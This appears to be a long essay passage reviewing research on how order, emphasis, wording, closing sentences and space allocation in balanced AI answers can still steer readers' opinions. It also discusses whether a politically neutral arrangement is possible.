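Epstein and colleagues also tested warnings. A banner stating that the rankings favoured one candidate cut the shift to 22.1%, and adding a label to each result cut it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results eliminated it. The alternating list still had to put one candidate first, and by the researchers' measure of ranking bias it leaned slightly towards Cameron (−0.39, compared with −2.86 for the list built to favour him).

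Noticing the bias did not protect people who had no warning. In the 2017 experiments, people who noticed the bias shifted less than others if they had seen an alert, but more if they had not. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* reports a similar result from the 2015 study. In one experiment, the 8.6% of participants who recognised the bias shifted further on average than the rest.

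There are good reasons not to apply these numbers to real elections or to balanced answers. The participants in the 2017 replication lived in 39 countries, so most of them presumably could not vote in Britain and knew little about the candidates beyond a short biography. They did one search on a fixed query and voted minutes later, with no campaign, friends or newspapers to counter the effect of the rankings. The rankings were also extreme, with every page about one candidate above every page about the other. Epstein's group counts many full or partial replications, but the ones described here are its own.

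By contrast, *This Is Not What We Ordered*, an independent study by Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), found that attitudes changed by about the same amount however strongly the ranking of search results favoured one side. The study gave people with mild opinions on five debated topics a set of results that was balanced overall. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the results they had actually examined.

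That points to a different mechanism from primacy. People rarely read 30 search results. Epstein and colleagues cite an industry study from February 2017 in which 62.3% of clicks went to the first three results and 88.6% to the first page. Someone who opens only the top three results in a list that favours Cameron reads only pro-Cameron pages, so the ranking works as a form of selection. On this account, the alternating list removed the effect because the few pages people opened came from both sides.

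Order has much less of this effect in a short balanced answer, because someone who reads the first paragraph will probably read the second. The comparison with search fits better as answers get longer. If an assistant writes 900 words and the reader stops after 400, that reader may never reach the second side. An answer that gives both sides on each point in turn would at least leave that reader with something from each.

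### Where an AI summary stands on a page

Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above the results. One experiment that predates today's AI summaries, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, added an answer box to a page of biased search results. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). But people with the box clicked on fewer results, 3.35 on average instead of 4.25. An answer at the top apparently can replace some of people's reading.

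Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested placement directly in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had the same twelve results for its topic, in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. A fifth of the participants saw only those results. The others also saw a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle of the page. Xu and colleagues had prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to write summaries that emphasised only the benefits or only the harms, using nothing that was not already in the results.

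Participants then rated the product or practice on three six-point scales, such as "bad" to "good", and the researchers averaged the three. Compared with no summary, a summary of benefits raised the average rating by 0.38 points and a summary of harms lowered it by 0.40.

Position had a smaller effect. Moving the summary from the middle to the top strengthened its influence on attitudes by 0.15 points when it covered benefits and 0.26 points when it covered harms. The two differences were jointly statistically significant (p = 0.021), but only the one for harms was significant on its own. These figures imply that a summary of harms lowered the rating by roughly 0.53 points at the top and 0.27 in the middle, so moving it to the top may have doubled its influence. Yet position accounted for only about 0.4% of the variation in attitudes that topic, familiarity and trust in AI left unexplained.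 It had no detectable effect on what people intended to do, such as drink raw milk, or on which policies they supported.

The result is a little fragile. Xu and colleagues departed slightly from the analysis they had registered in advance, although they explain why. Participants also couldn't click on anything, and some may have stopped reading before they reached the middle of the page. In that case the experiment measured both whether and when people saw the summary. Position may have mattered more to people who knew little about the topic, which would fit the evidence from ballots, but this pattern appeared only for summaries of benefits and was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

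### Before or after other people's opinions

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed participants the material in stages to make sure they saw all of it. They asked 278 Americans to imagine that a friend wanted them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table or rubbish bags. Each participant judged all four products, starting with the product's description from Amazon. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. After each stage, participants rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

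Wang and colleagues edited Amazon's real summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, so that a camera with "fast" autofocus in one had "slow" autofocus in the other. The reviews were also either all positive or all negative, and sometimes conflicted with the summary. The researchers measured a source's influence by how much a participant's rating changed straight after reading it, counting the change as positive if it went in the source's direction. A person who went from 4 to 2 after a negative summary would score +2, and a person who went from 4 to 5 would score −1.

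The main estimate of the order effect was 0.250 for attitude and 0.221 for purchase intent, on five-point scales where the largest possible move is 4. On average, people who saw the summary first moved about a quarter of a point further towards each source than people who saw the reviews first. However, this estimate averages the effects for summaries and reviews. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, while the summaries had about half a point more influence when they came first (0.503 for attitude and 0.442 for purchase intent in a separate analysis).

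Even the half point is an average over positive and negative summaries. The coefficients from the separate analysis imply these shifts towards the summary for someone whose previous rating was average.

| Summary | Outcome | Shift when read before the reviews | Shift when read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attitude | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Negative | Purchase intent | 1.35 | 0.56 |
| Positive | Attitude | 0.30 | 0.16 |
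| Positive | Purchase intent | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Almost all of the order effect came from negative summaries, which had more than twice as much influence when they came before the reviews as when they came after. Positive summaries had little influence in either position, perhaps because the product description had already given most people a good opinion, which left little room for improvement.

Wang and colleagues interpret the results as anchoring, in which people fix on the first source and adjust too little afterwards. Repetition could be a simpler explanation for some of the pattern. A summary read after four reviews often repeats what the reader already knows, which is no reason to change their attitude again. When the summary and the reviews agreed, 55% of attitude ratings didn't change after the summary. The reviews kept their influence when they came second, perhaps because people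 trust other customers more (one participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI") or because reviews contain details that a summary leaves out.

Participants were not very good at noticing the summary's influence. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their rating more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases.

Wang and colleagues' participants rated the product after each source, which probably made order effects more likely. In the homeopathy experiments, order stopped mattering when participants didn't give that kind of rating. A shopper who scrolls through a summary and a few reviews without scoring anything might be less sensitive to order than Wang's participants were.

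### Reversing the two sides of one answer

Both AI experiments varied the position of a one-sided summary relative to other material. Neither reversed the order of the two sides within a single balanced answer, so they don't show whether OpenAI's tax reply would have a different effect if it began with the opponents' side.

Testing whether order matters would require two versions of the same answer, with the two sides' paragraphs swapped and as little else changed as possible. The two tax answers compared earlier would not work, because they also differ in their moral arguments and hedges. Even the word "however" could affect the result, because it turns whichever side comes second into a reply to the first. One solution would be to test each order with and without the word.

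Participants would be split at random into two equal groups, one for each version. They would read at their own pace and give their opinion once, at the end. To measure small changes precisely, the researchers would also need to know each person's earlier opinion, but asking just before people read the answer might make them defend what they had just said. The researchers could instead ask a week or two beforehand, in an unrelated survey.

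The experiment would also need to be large. Suppose that reversing the order makes a 2-point difference on a 100-point scale, about as large as the shifts Potter and colleagues found, and that opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points. An experiment with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 2,450 people per version. If earlier and later opinions had a correlation of 0.8, about 880 per version would be enough. Detecting opposite effects in attentive and distracted readers would take more people, because the experiment would have to compare the order effect between the two groups.

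The topics should include some that people have barely thought about, since evidence from ballots suggests that order matters most for these. The researchers should also ask some participants for their opinion immediately and others a week later. If the results resemble those of Miller and Campbell's trial, the two versions would have much the same effect on the first day, but the side that came first would have an advantage a week later.

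## Does it matter how much room and force each side gets?

A balanced answer can give two sides the same number of words and still make one far more convincing. Emphasis consists of length, strength of argument and wording. Length is the easiest to equalise, but research on persuasion suggests it matters least, except where extra words add facts.

### Repetition against strength

Political scientists studied this problem before chatbots existed. Early framing experiments usually gave people a single frame and measured how far their opinions moved. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, objected that people in a democracy normally hear from both sides. In one experiment, they asked people whether a group with extreme views should have the right to hold a public rally. The question mentioned free speech for some people,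 the risk of violence for others, both for a third group and neither for a fourth. A single frame moved people in its direction, but those who heard both tended to choose the position that fitted their existing values.

The experiment set one serious consideration against another and did not test what happens when one side gets a good argument and the other a poor one. If its result held generally, each side's frame would offset the other's, and a balanced answer would be fairly safe.

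Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) tested this in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*. Before the main experiment, they asked a separate group of people to rate how effective each argument was. They counted arguments with high ratings as strong and those with low ratings as weak. This gave them four arguments about a proposal to limit urban growth.

| | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
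| For the limits | They preserve open space | They help build closer communities |
| Against the limits | They raise economic costs, such as house prices | They ask voters to decide on technical matters |

Chong and Druckman then randomly assigned participants to read different combinations of these arguments, varying which sides were included, how strong each side's argument was and how often it appeared. Strength mattered much more than repetition. Strong arguments moved opinion, while weak ones mostly did not, even when repeated. Hearing both sides reduced the influence of framing but did not remove it, because a strong argument still beat a weak one. There were also signs that a weak argument could backfire when paired with a strong one from the other side, perhaps because the contrast made the weak argument's side seem to lack good reasons.

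Suppose an assistant answers a question about urban growth limits with two paragraphs of 60 words each. The first gives the argument that the limits would preserve open space, and the second gives the argument that voters are poorly placed to judge planning rules. Neither paragraph endorses a view, but the reader would probably end up more favourable to the limits. If the two arguments were instead that the limits would create closer communities and that they would raise house prices, the same reader would probably move the other way. Doubling the length of the weaker paragraph would do little to correct either answer if the extra words only restated the same point.

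The ratings measure how convincing people find an argument, not how sound it is. A frightening but false claim could count as strong, and a correct point about tax incidence could count as weak because few people follow it. The ratings are also averages, and an argument from religious duty may convince one reader completely and another not at all. An assistant asked for each side's "strongest" argument could therefore look for the one most likely to persuade the public, the one the side's own supporters value most, or the one experts find hardest to answer.

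### Facts as a source of force

The best evidence on what makes a case strong in AI-written text comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models, in conversations that covered 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position, using one of eight strategies chosen at random. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

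The most effective strategy was to provide facts and evidence. It moved people 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion did worse than that basic instruction, including moral reframing, which puts a case in terms of the listener's own values.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. Its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.87). Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among models whose later training was done by their developers.

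Those percentages apply to differences in persuasiveness between combinations of model and instructions, so they do not mean that facts accounted for 44% of anyone's opinion. An average conversation contained 5.6 claims and moved people 9.4 points. At 0.30 points per claim, the claims would account for only about 1.7 of those points, if the relationship were linear down to zero claims. The researchers also randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. An instruction to give evidence may also change a reply's length, structure and tone, and those changes may explain some of the effect.

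Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the rate for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to focus on information. False claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. Telling one model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive, and after accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no evidence that having more inaccurate ones helped. But participants do not seem to have penalised the errors much either, which suggests that a wrong figure may make a paragraph nearly as persuasive as a right one.

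### When length brings more facts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The strongest human group was 56 competitive debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international tournament. The debaters helped choose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could earn bonuses for doing well. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. The AI, instructed to focus on providing information, moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

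The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether this explained the AI's advantage, the researchers added a version that replied in about 51 words after about 92 seconds. They compared it with 43 of the debaters, who had returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. The unrestricted AI still beat these coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted version's advantage was 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). People talked with the restricted AI for as many turns as with the unrestricted one, so the difference did not come from longer conversations.

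This seems to conflict with Chong and Druckman, who found that repetition hardly mattered. But their participants saw the same consideration repeated, whereas a model with 294 words can add new claims. Giving one side more room probably helps that side when the assistant adds new information, and much less when it makes the same point at greater length.

The experiment restricted speed and length together, so it cannot show how much of the lost advantage came from shorter replies. Speed should matter less to someone who reads a single finished answer. The results for the coached debaters also give reason to doubt that anyone can become more persuasive just by adding facts. After coaching, they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, or about 1.6 more, but the gain of 1.0 point in persuasiveness was not statistically distinguishable from zero. At the rate from the 2025 experiments,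 1.6 claims would add only about half a point, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

### From persuading to presenting two sides

These models were told to persuade people of one position, which a balanced answer is not meant to do. A balanced answer also includes opposing claims, and its reader usually cannot be sure which side, if any, the assistant would take. So 8 or 10 points is not a good estimate of a balanced answer's likely influence.

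In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message written by the same model, a gap of 2.94 points. The fixed message therefore moved people by about 7 points. It is closer in form to a balanced answer than the conversation is, although it argued for only one side.

The importance of concrete information probably carries over to balanced answers. If claims on opposite sides simply cancel and each claim shifts the reader by 0.30 points, an answer with six checkable claims for a policy and two against would push the reader 1.2 points towards it. Both assumptions are untested for balanced answers, and the 0.30 figure comes from conversations meant to persuade. Still, the estimate is only a little below the shifts that Potter and colleagues measured among voters.

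An imbalance of this kind can arise even if the model has no preference, because the cases for two positions often rest on different kinds of reason. Supporters of a tax on the rich can cite revenue estimates, while opponents who believe that people have a right to what they earn have no comparable figure. If the assistant gives each case 60 words, one paragraph may contain four checkable facts and the other a principle. Leaving out some of the estimates would withhold relevant information from the reader. Adding figures for the opponents, such as the sums that wealthy people have moved abroad, could replace their moral objection with an economic one that they may not share.

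Padding the thinner side can also make an answer less accurate. GPT-4o's accuracy fell when it was told to give as much evidence as it could. An assistant trying to match the number of claims on each side would face some of the same pressure, and might produce a doubtful statistic for the side with fewer good ones.

It is unclear whether the number of facts or the strength of the best argument would matter more when an answer presents both sides. Chong and Druckman varied the strength of competing arguments but used short passages written by researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues counted facts in realistic AI text, but without competing arguments. An experiment could combine the two approaches by keeping each side's paragraph the same length and separately varying whether it includes that side's highest-rated argument and how many checkable facts it contains.

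### Labels, hedges and attribution

Wording can change the force of an argument without changing its length or subject. A loaded term includes a judgement of the thing it names. "Death tax" and "estate tax" refer to the same tax, and calling something a "loophole" implies that nobody should benefit from it. The effect of attributing a claim depends on whom the assistant credits. "Most economists expect" gives a claim authority, while "some believe" suggests that many people don't.

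Uneven hedging can be correct. If there is good evidence that a congestion charge cuts traffic but poor evidence that it closes shops, it is accurate to say that the charge "reduces traffic" and "may harm some shops". Hedging both claims equally would create false balance. Uneven hedging is a problem when two claims have similar support and only one gets a "may", because readers can't tell that the difference reflects habit rather than evidence.

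Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested how much such changes matter to readers. They took ten opinion headlines, with their subheadings, from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel. A pilot group of conservatives had trusted these ten least out of twenty. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini reword the headlines and subheadings in two ways.

In the first experiment, the model could only replace emotive words with milder synonyms. In the headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission". In the second experiment, the model could restructure the sentence, and the headline became "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination", which attributes the accusation to unnamed people.

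The first experiment included 176 Republicans, and the second included 176 Republicans and 172 Democrats. Each person saw all ten headlines, some in their original form and some reworded, and rated them on seven-point scales. The table shows how much the rewording changed the ratings on average.

| Rating | Synonyms, Republicans | Restructured, Republicans | Restructured, Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
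| Biased against the reader's own side | −0.09 | −0.38 | 0.05 |
| Trustworthy | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Reader would consider the perspective | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.10 |

The synonyms had no detectable effect on any rating. The restructured headlines improved all four ratings among Republicans, while among Democrats only the small rise in trust was statistically significant. (The figures for restructured headlines come from an analysis that also included simulated readers. The effects on Republicans are slightly smaller when only the human participants are analysed, such as 0.37 for trust.) The effects were strongest among people who trusted the news media least.

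Feroz and Kunst had worried that Democrats would find the softer headlines diluted, but Democrats did not rate them worse on any measure. This is encouraging for an editor who wants to reach both parties. It is a concern for balanced answers, because it suggests that an assistant can weaken one side's claim without that side's supporters objecting.

The restructured version weakened the claim. MSNBC's subheading said that the White House was making it easier for businesses to discriminate. The new one said that it "intends to simplify hiring regulations", and that this "could permit" discriminatory practices. The rewrite presented the government's description of its own aim in the outlet's voice and reduced the criticism to a possibility. When a separate group of conservatives compared the original and restructured headlines, 38.1% of their judgements were that a factual claim had been added,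 removed or changed, compared with 24.0% for the synonym versions. The researchers had also asked the model for a "conservative communication style", so the extra trust among Republicans may show that the text had moved towards them rather than towards neutrality.

The experiment has other limits. All ten headlines came from one outlet in the same week of April 2025, and the researchers picked them because conservatives distrusted them, so trust had plenty of room to rise. No one tested whether liberals respond the same way to reworded headlines from a conservative outlet. A headline also gives readers nothing to check the new wording against, whereas an answer of several paragraphs does. The restructuring changed hedges, attribution and sentence structure together, so the results do not isolate the effect of any one of them. Most importantly for residual steering, Feroz and Kunst measured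 whether people trusted a headline and would consider its perspective, but not whether their views of the policy changed. A hedge might make a claim less forceful but its source more credible, so it could either increase or reduce the claim's effect on opinion.

Feroz and Kunst gave six OpenAI models the profiles of the human participants and asked them to rate the same headlines. All six models responded to the synonyms, which had no detectable effect on people. The synonyms lowered o3-mini's ratings of bias by 0.44 points, compared with 0.09 among people. A developer who used models to judge whether an answer's wording was fair could therefore put a lot of effort into replacing emotive adjectives and miss the order of the clauses and the choice of who makes the claim.

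But single words sometimes matter. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, has asked some people about spending on "welfare" and others about spending on "assistance to the poor". Far more people say the country spends too little when asked about "assistance to the poor". The two labels probably make people think of different recipients, while "attack" and "criticism" only describe the same act more or less harshly. When an assistant answers a question about a contested policy, its name for the policy may therefore deserve more care than the adjectives around it.

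### The closing sentence

Many balanced answers end with a sentence that belongs to neither side. Readers may take it as the assistant's own judgement, since it comes after the attributed views and usually has no hedge. It is also the last thing they read, so it would influence them more if there is a recency effect.

A closing sentence can favour a side by what it mentions. For example, an answer about growth limits might discuss open space, house prices and landowners' rights, then end by saying that the decision depends on how a town weighs its countryside against its housing needs. That ending leaves out the landowners' objection and repeats the other two considerations. Chong and Druckman's results suggest that repetition adds little, although repeating a news frame can strengthen its effect when the two exposures come close together, as they do within one answer.

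Recommending a compromise goes further. "A modest increase may be the best way forward" is a position on taxing the wealthy, and people who want a large increase and people who want none would both disagree with it. By the definition used here, an answer that ends that way is not balanced.

Even the closing line of OpenAI's tax reply assumes that the question is a trade-off between aims such as revenue, fairness and efficiency. Someone who believes that the state has no right to take a larger share from some people than from others does not think that extra revenue could justify it, and someone who regards extreme wealth as unjust in itself may not care much about efficiency. Both might accept the reply's summary of their opponents' views as fair and still object to its last line. An assistant could avoid the problem by ending after the second side's case, but then that side would have the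 final word.

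## Is there a neutral way to arrange a contested answer?

There are good arguments that no arrangement of a contested answer is neutral by every reasonable standard, but this doesn't mean that all arrangements are equally fair.

### Something has to come first

In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) use the term "choice architect" for a person who creates the environment in which other people make decisions. Their first example is an imaginary director of food services for a city's schools, who tries out different ways of displaying the food. She finds that children are more likely to eat what is at the beginning or end of the line than what is in the middle. She cannot avoid having this influence, even if she dislikes it, because something will be at the front whether she orders the dishes by price, alphabetically or by drawing lots.

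An assistant is in much the same position when someone asks about taxing the rich. Even if it put the opposing arguments in two columns, it would have to choose which side went on the left.

Influence is harder to define for an answer about a contested question than for a choice of lunch. To say that a reply pushed readers towards the tax, a researcher must compare their views with some baseline, such as the views of people who didn't read it. If average support on a 100-point scale is 50 among those people and 54 among readers, the reply pushed readers four points by that baseline. But the people who didn't read the reply got their opinions from newspapers, relatives and earlier AI answers, any of which may have been slanted. If most of them greatly underestimate how much the tax would raise, a good reply should change their views, and one that left their support at 50 would have left them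 misinformed.

Jillian Fisher, who led the earlier experiment with liberal and conservative chatbots, has since made a broader case with another group of co-authors. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, take neutrality to mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They argue that it is impossible in theory for several reasons:

- The ideal of neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
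- The middle of the political spectrum is not neutral, because moderate views are political positions too.
- Taking no position implicitly favors whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody could confirm that a decision was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and other people cannot fully know the decision-maker's intentions.

They add that training text and human ratings contain biases, and that even a model that was neutral on average could give a particular person a slanted reply, because its replies vary at random.

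Some of these reasons matter less for balanced answers. The point about moderate views counts against an assistant that recommends a compromise, but not against one that reports several positions. Residual steering does not depend on intentions, and a randomised experiment can estimate an answer's average consequences. Fisher and colleagues accept that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who share the values behind it.

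The point about favouring the stronger side is more troubling because it applies even to a bare statement of fact. In their example, a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools. If the assistant avoids the question and replies that the current share is 30%, the user may take that as an endorsement of 30%.

### Neutrality by degrees

Every ballot has to list some name first. California draws the order by lot, rather than always putting the governor's party first. Voters may still favour the first name, but the lottery doesn't reserve that advantage for one party. An assistant that put supporters of a tax first in a random half of its replies would be fairer in the same sense than one that always did so, although each reader would still see only one order.

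Economist Richard Thaler and legal scholar Cass Sunstein make a similar argument in an earlier article. They say that because some arranging is inevitable, people can ask which kind of influence to have on others' choices instead of whether to have any. Their standard is that an arrangement should help people make better choices "as judged by themselves".

This standard works fairly well for lunch, because a child who wants to eat less sugar can later say whether the layout helped. It works badly for a contested question, because the answer can change the views that the reader uses to judge it. A reader who came to support the tax after reading a lopsided reply will probably say that the reply improved their view, and so would a reader who came to oppose it after a reply slanted the other way. A standard for balanced answers probably has to be one that people could accept before knowing which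 side it would help.

Fisher and colleagues also reject the idea that all influence is equal. They rely on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, covering single replies, whole systems and the range of AI systems available to the public.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | A drawback they identify |
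|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Users may not get information they need |
| Reply | Avoidance | The assistant gives related information without answering | Users may be confused or read a fact as an endorsement |
| Reply | Reasonable pluralism | The assistant presents all reasonable viewpoints | Weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Reply | Output transparency | The assistant or another tool labels a biased reply as biased | The biased reply can still do harm |
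| System | Uniform neutrality | The assistant treats all users and comparable topics alike | It cannot tailor replies to a user's needs |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The assistant mirrors each user's bias | It may reinforce that bias |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | Users who know about a bias can still be influenced by it |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Companies offer systems with different biases | Contradictory answers may confuse users |

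Of the eight, reasonable pluralism is the one that produces a balanced answer. Fisher and colleagues define it formally as a reply that contains a set of *m* reasonable viewpoints. In mathematics a set has no order, and this definition says nothing about how long or forceful each viewpoint is. An assistant could therefore meet it with either of the two tax replies compared earlier. In their own test, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in reply to 99.3% of political opinion prompts, but this doesn't reveal how it arranged them. (GPT-4o also labelled the replies, and human checkers agreed with its labels about 75% of the time on a small sample.)

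Raz's point is useful only if we can tell which of two answers is further from neutral. That requires a baseline, and people can reasonably defend several.

### Sharing out 300 words

A hypothetical town has a river that keeps flooding. In a poll, 60% of residents want a higher flood wall, 30% want to restore the wetlands upstream so they hold more water, and 10% want to move the houses nearest the river. A resident asks an AI assistant what the town should do, and the assistant has 300 words to cover the three views.

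One rule would give each view 100 words. Another would divide the words by public support, giving the wall 180, the wetlands 90 and moving the houses 30. A third would divide them by expert opinion. Suppose the town asks 100 flood specialists which plan would prevent the most damage, and 20 choose the wall, 50 the wetlands and 30 moving the houses. The wall would then get 60 words, the wetlands 150 and moving the houses 90.

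The specialists have answered only part of the resident's question. They know more than other people about where the water will go, but not about whether a family should have to leave a home it has owned for 40 years. The assistant could use 150 words for the plans' likely effects, divided among them according to expert opinion, and 150 for the values at stake, divided equally. The wetlands, for example, would get 75 words from the first half and 50 from the second.

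| Rule | Flood wall | Wetlands | Moving houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal room | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Public support | 180 | 90 | 30 |
| Expert opinion | 60 | 150 | 90 |
| Half by expert opinion, half equal | 80 | 125 | 95 |

Each rule also depends on another choice. Equal room depends on how the assistant counts the views. If it counts a concrete wall and an earth bank as separate proposals, each of the four views gets 75 words, and barriers get 150 in total instead of 100. Public support depends on whose support the assistant measures. If a national poll on flooding split 40/35/25, moving the houses would get 75 words instead of 30. Expert opinion depends on who counts as an expert and what the town asks them. A panel of builders might prefer the wall.

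None of these rules determines which view comes first or how good an argument each one gets.

We can still use the numbers to compare some answers without agreeing on a baseline. Suppose one answer gives the wall 290 words, the wetlands 10 and moving the houses none, while another gives them 120, 110 and 70. The table shows how many words would have to move between views for each answer to match each of the three simple rules.

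| Rule | 290 / 10 / 0 | 120 / 110 / 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal room | 190 | 30 |
| Public support | 110 | 60 |
| Expert opinion | 230 | 60 |

The second answer is closer by all three, so supporters of any of them could agree that it divides the space more fairly. They would find it harder to agree on a choice between 180/90/30 and 60/150/90, because each of those answers matches one of the rules exactly. So even without a neutral arrangement, some answers are fairer than others, though some comparisons remain unsettled.

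### When equal room misleads

Giving each side equal space is most misleading when the evidence strongly favors one side. In the best-known study of this problem, *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how four leading American newspapers covered global warming from 1988 to 2002. They compared a random sample of 636 articles with the scientific consensus, which they drew mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research.

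Boykoff and Boykoff found that 52.65% of the 340 newspaper articles that covered the causes of warming gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to it and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35.29% included both views but emphasised the human contribution, which they judged closest to the science. They concluded that balancing the two views had biased the newspapers' coverage. They acknowledged that no absolute standard of undistorted coverage exists, and defined bias as a departure from the scientific consensus.

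Boykoff and Boykoff's findings on what to do about warming are harder to interpret. Among 367 articles on that question, 78.20% gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from cautious to urgent and from voluntary to mandatory. They counted this as bias too, because they believed scientists agreed that immediate, mandatory action was needed. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that coverage of the science had a problem, but objects that the study confuses what the science says with what ought to be done.

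The objection seems right. Climate scientists can say how much warming to expect from a given level of emissions, but whether to limit emissions by law also depends on how people weigh present costs against harm to later generations. Part of Boykoff and Boykoff's evidence for a consensus on action was a 1992 treaty, which records what governments agreed to, not what researchers found. An assistant would create false balance if it gave equal room to the two views about the cause of warming, but not necessarily if it gave equal room to voluntary and mandatory measures.

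Newspapers have since become much less likely to balance the two views about the cause of climate change. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, examined 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles that took a discernible view of the causes, 90% accurately represented the science and about 6% gave false balance. However, Pielke, in *Climate Journalism is Broken*, argues that the campaign against false balance went too far and that climate reporting now typically leaves out differences of opinion. These newspaper figures don't resolve this, because they cover only the causes of climate change, on which experts largely agree, and not what to do about it.

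### Why stating the consensus may not be enough

An assistant could try giving each side a paragraph and then stating how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested a similar arrangement. He showed 393 Americans one of four statements about economics, along with the percentages of a real panel of economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed.

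| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel-economy standards | 93 | 5 | 2 |
| Letting taxis raise prices at busy times makes consumers better off | 86 | 10 | 4 |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40 | 35 | 24 |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38 | 27 | 36 |

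Some participants saw only the percentages. Others also read two short comments, one from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. On the two statements with a strong consensus, people who read the comments thought there was less agreement among the economists and were less likely to say there was enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the two statements that divided the panel.

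This result is worrying because everyone could see the exact percentages. By this evidence, an assistant could report that 93% of economists favour a carbon tax, then give each side one paragraph, and still leave readers thinking that economists are divided. Koehler suggests that people may forget that someone deliberately chose the dissenting comment, that two opposing comments may make them think of opinion as split in two, and that conflict may make them feel less certain in general.

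He found a similar effect when people estimated films' review scores from counts of good and bad reviews. Adding the most positive and most negative excerpts made people worse at telling well-liked films from mediocre ones. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations in two experiments and 0.59 in a third, where participants had to read each excerpt in order to rate it. Readers of a balanced answer usually pay more attention to the arguments than to a percentage, so the effect on them could be closer to the larger figure.

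The economics experiment also produced one order effect. On a five-point scale, people's belief that there was enough agreement to guide policy averaged 3.25 when the comment from the economist who agreed came first and 2.87 when the other comment came first. The order of the comments had no detectable effect on how much agreement people perceived, and neither did whether the percentages appeared before or after the comments.

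Koehler mainly measured what people thought the economists believed, not whether their own opinions changed. He also chose topics that few participants were likely to feel strongly about. Many people do have strong views on climate change, and three experiments on that subject by Imundo and David Rapp (2021) likewise found that contrarian views lowered the perceived expert consensus, even when they appeared alongside the consensus view. But participants gave less weight to climate change deniers when they were told about the broader consensus, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting*.

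These results are compatible, because telling readers how far experts agree can reduce the effect of a pair of opposing comments without removing it. An assistant would probably do better to let the consensus shape the whole answer than to give each side an equal paragraph and add a note about the consensus. Koehler suggests testing sets of comments in which each view appears in proportion to its support among experts, so that nine comments might support a carbon tax and one oppose it.

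### When proportional room entrenches the majority

Giving each view space in proportion to its support avoids presenting a fringe view as half of a debate. OpenAI's Model Spec includes a rule of this kind. But if support means public support, an unpopular view gets little chance to become more popular.

In 1958, only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people. Under the proportional rule, a 300-word answer would have given their view 12 words, barely enough to mention it and too few to argue for it. The majority's reasons would have filled most of the answer, although most readers already knew them. If millions of people had read such answers, the answers might have influenced the next poll, which the assistant would then have used to divide the space again.

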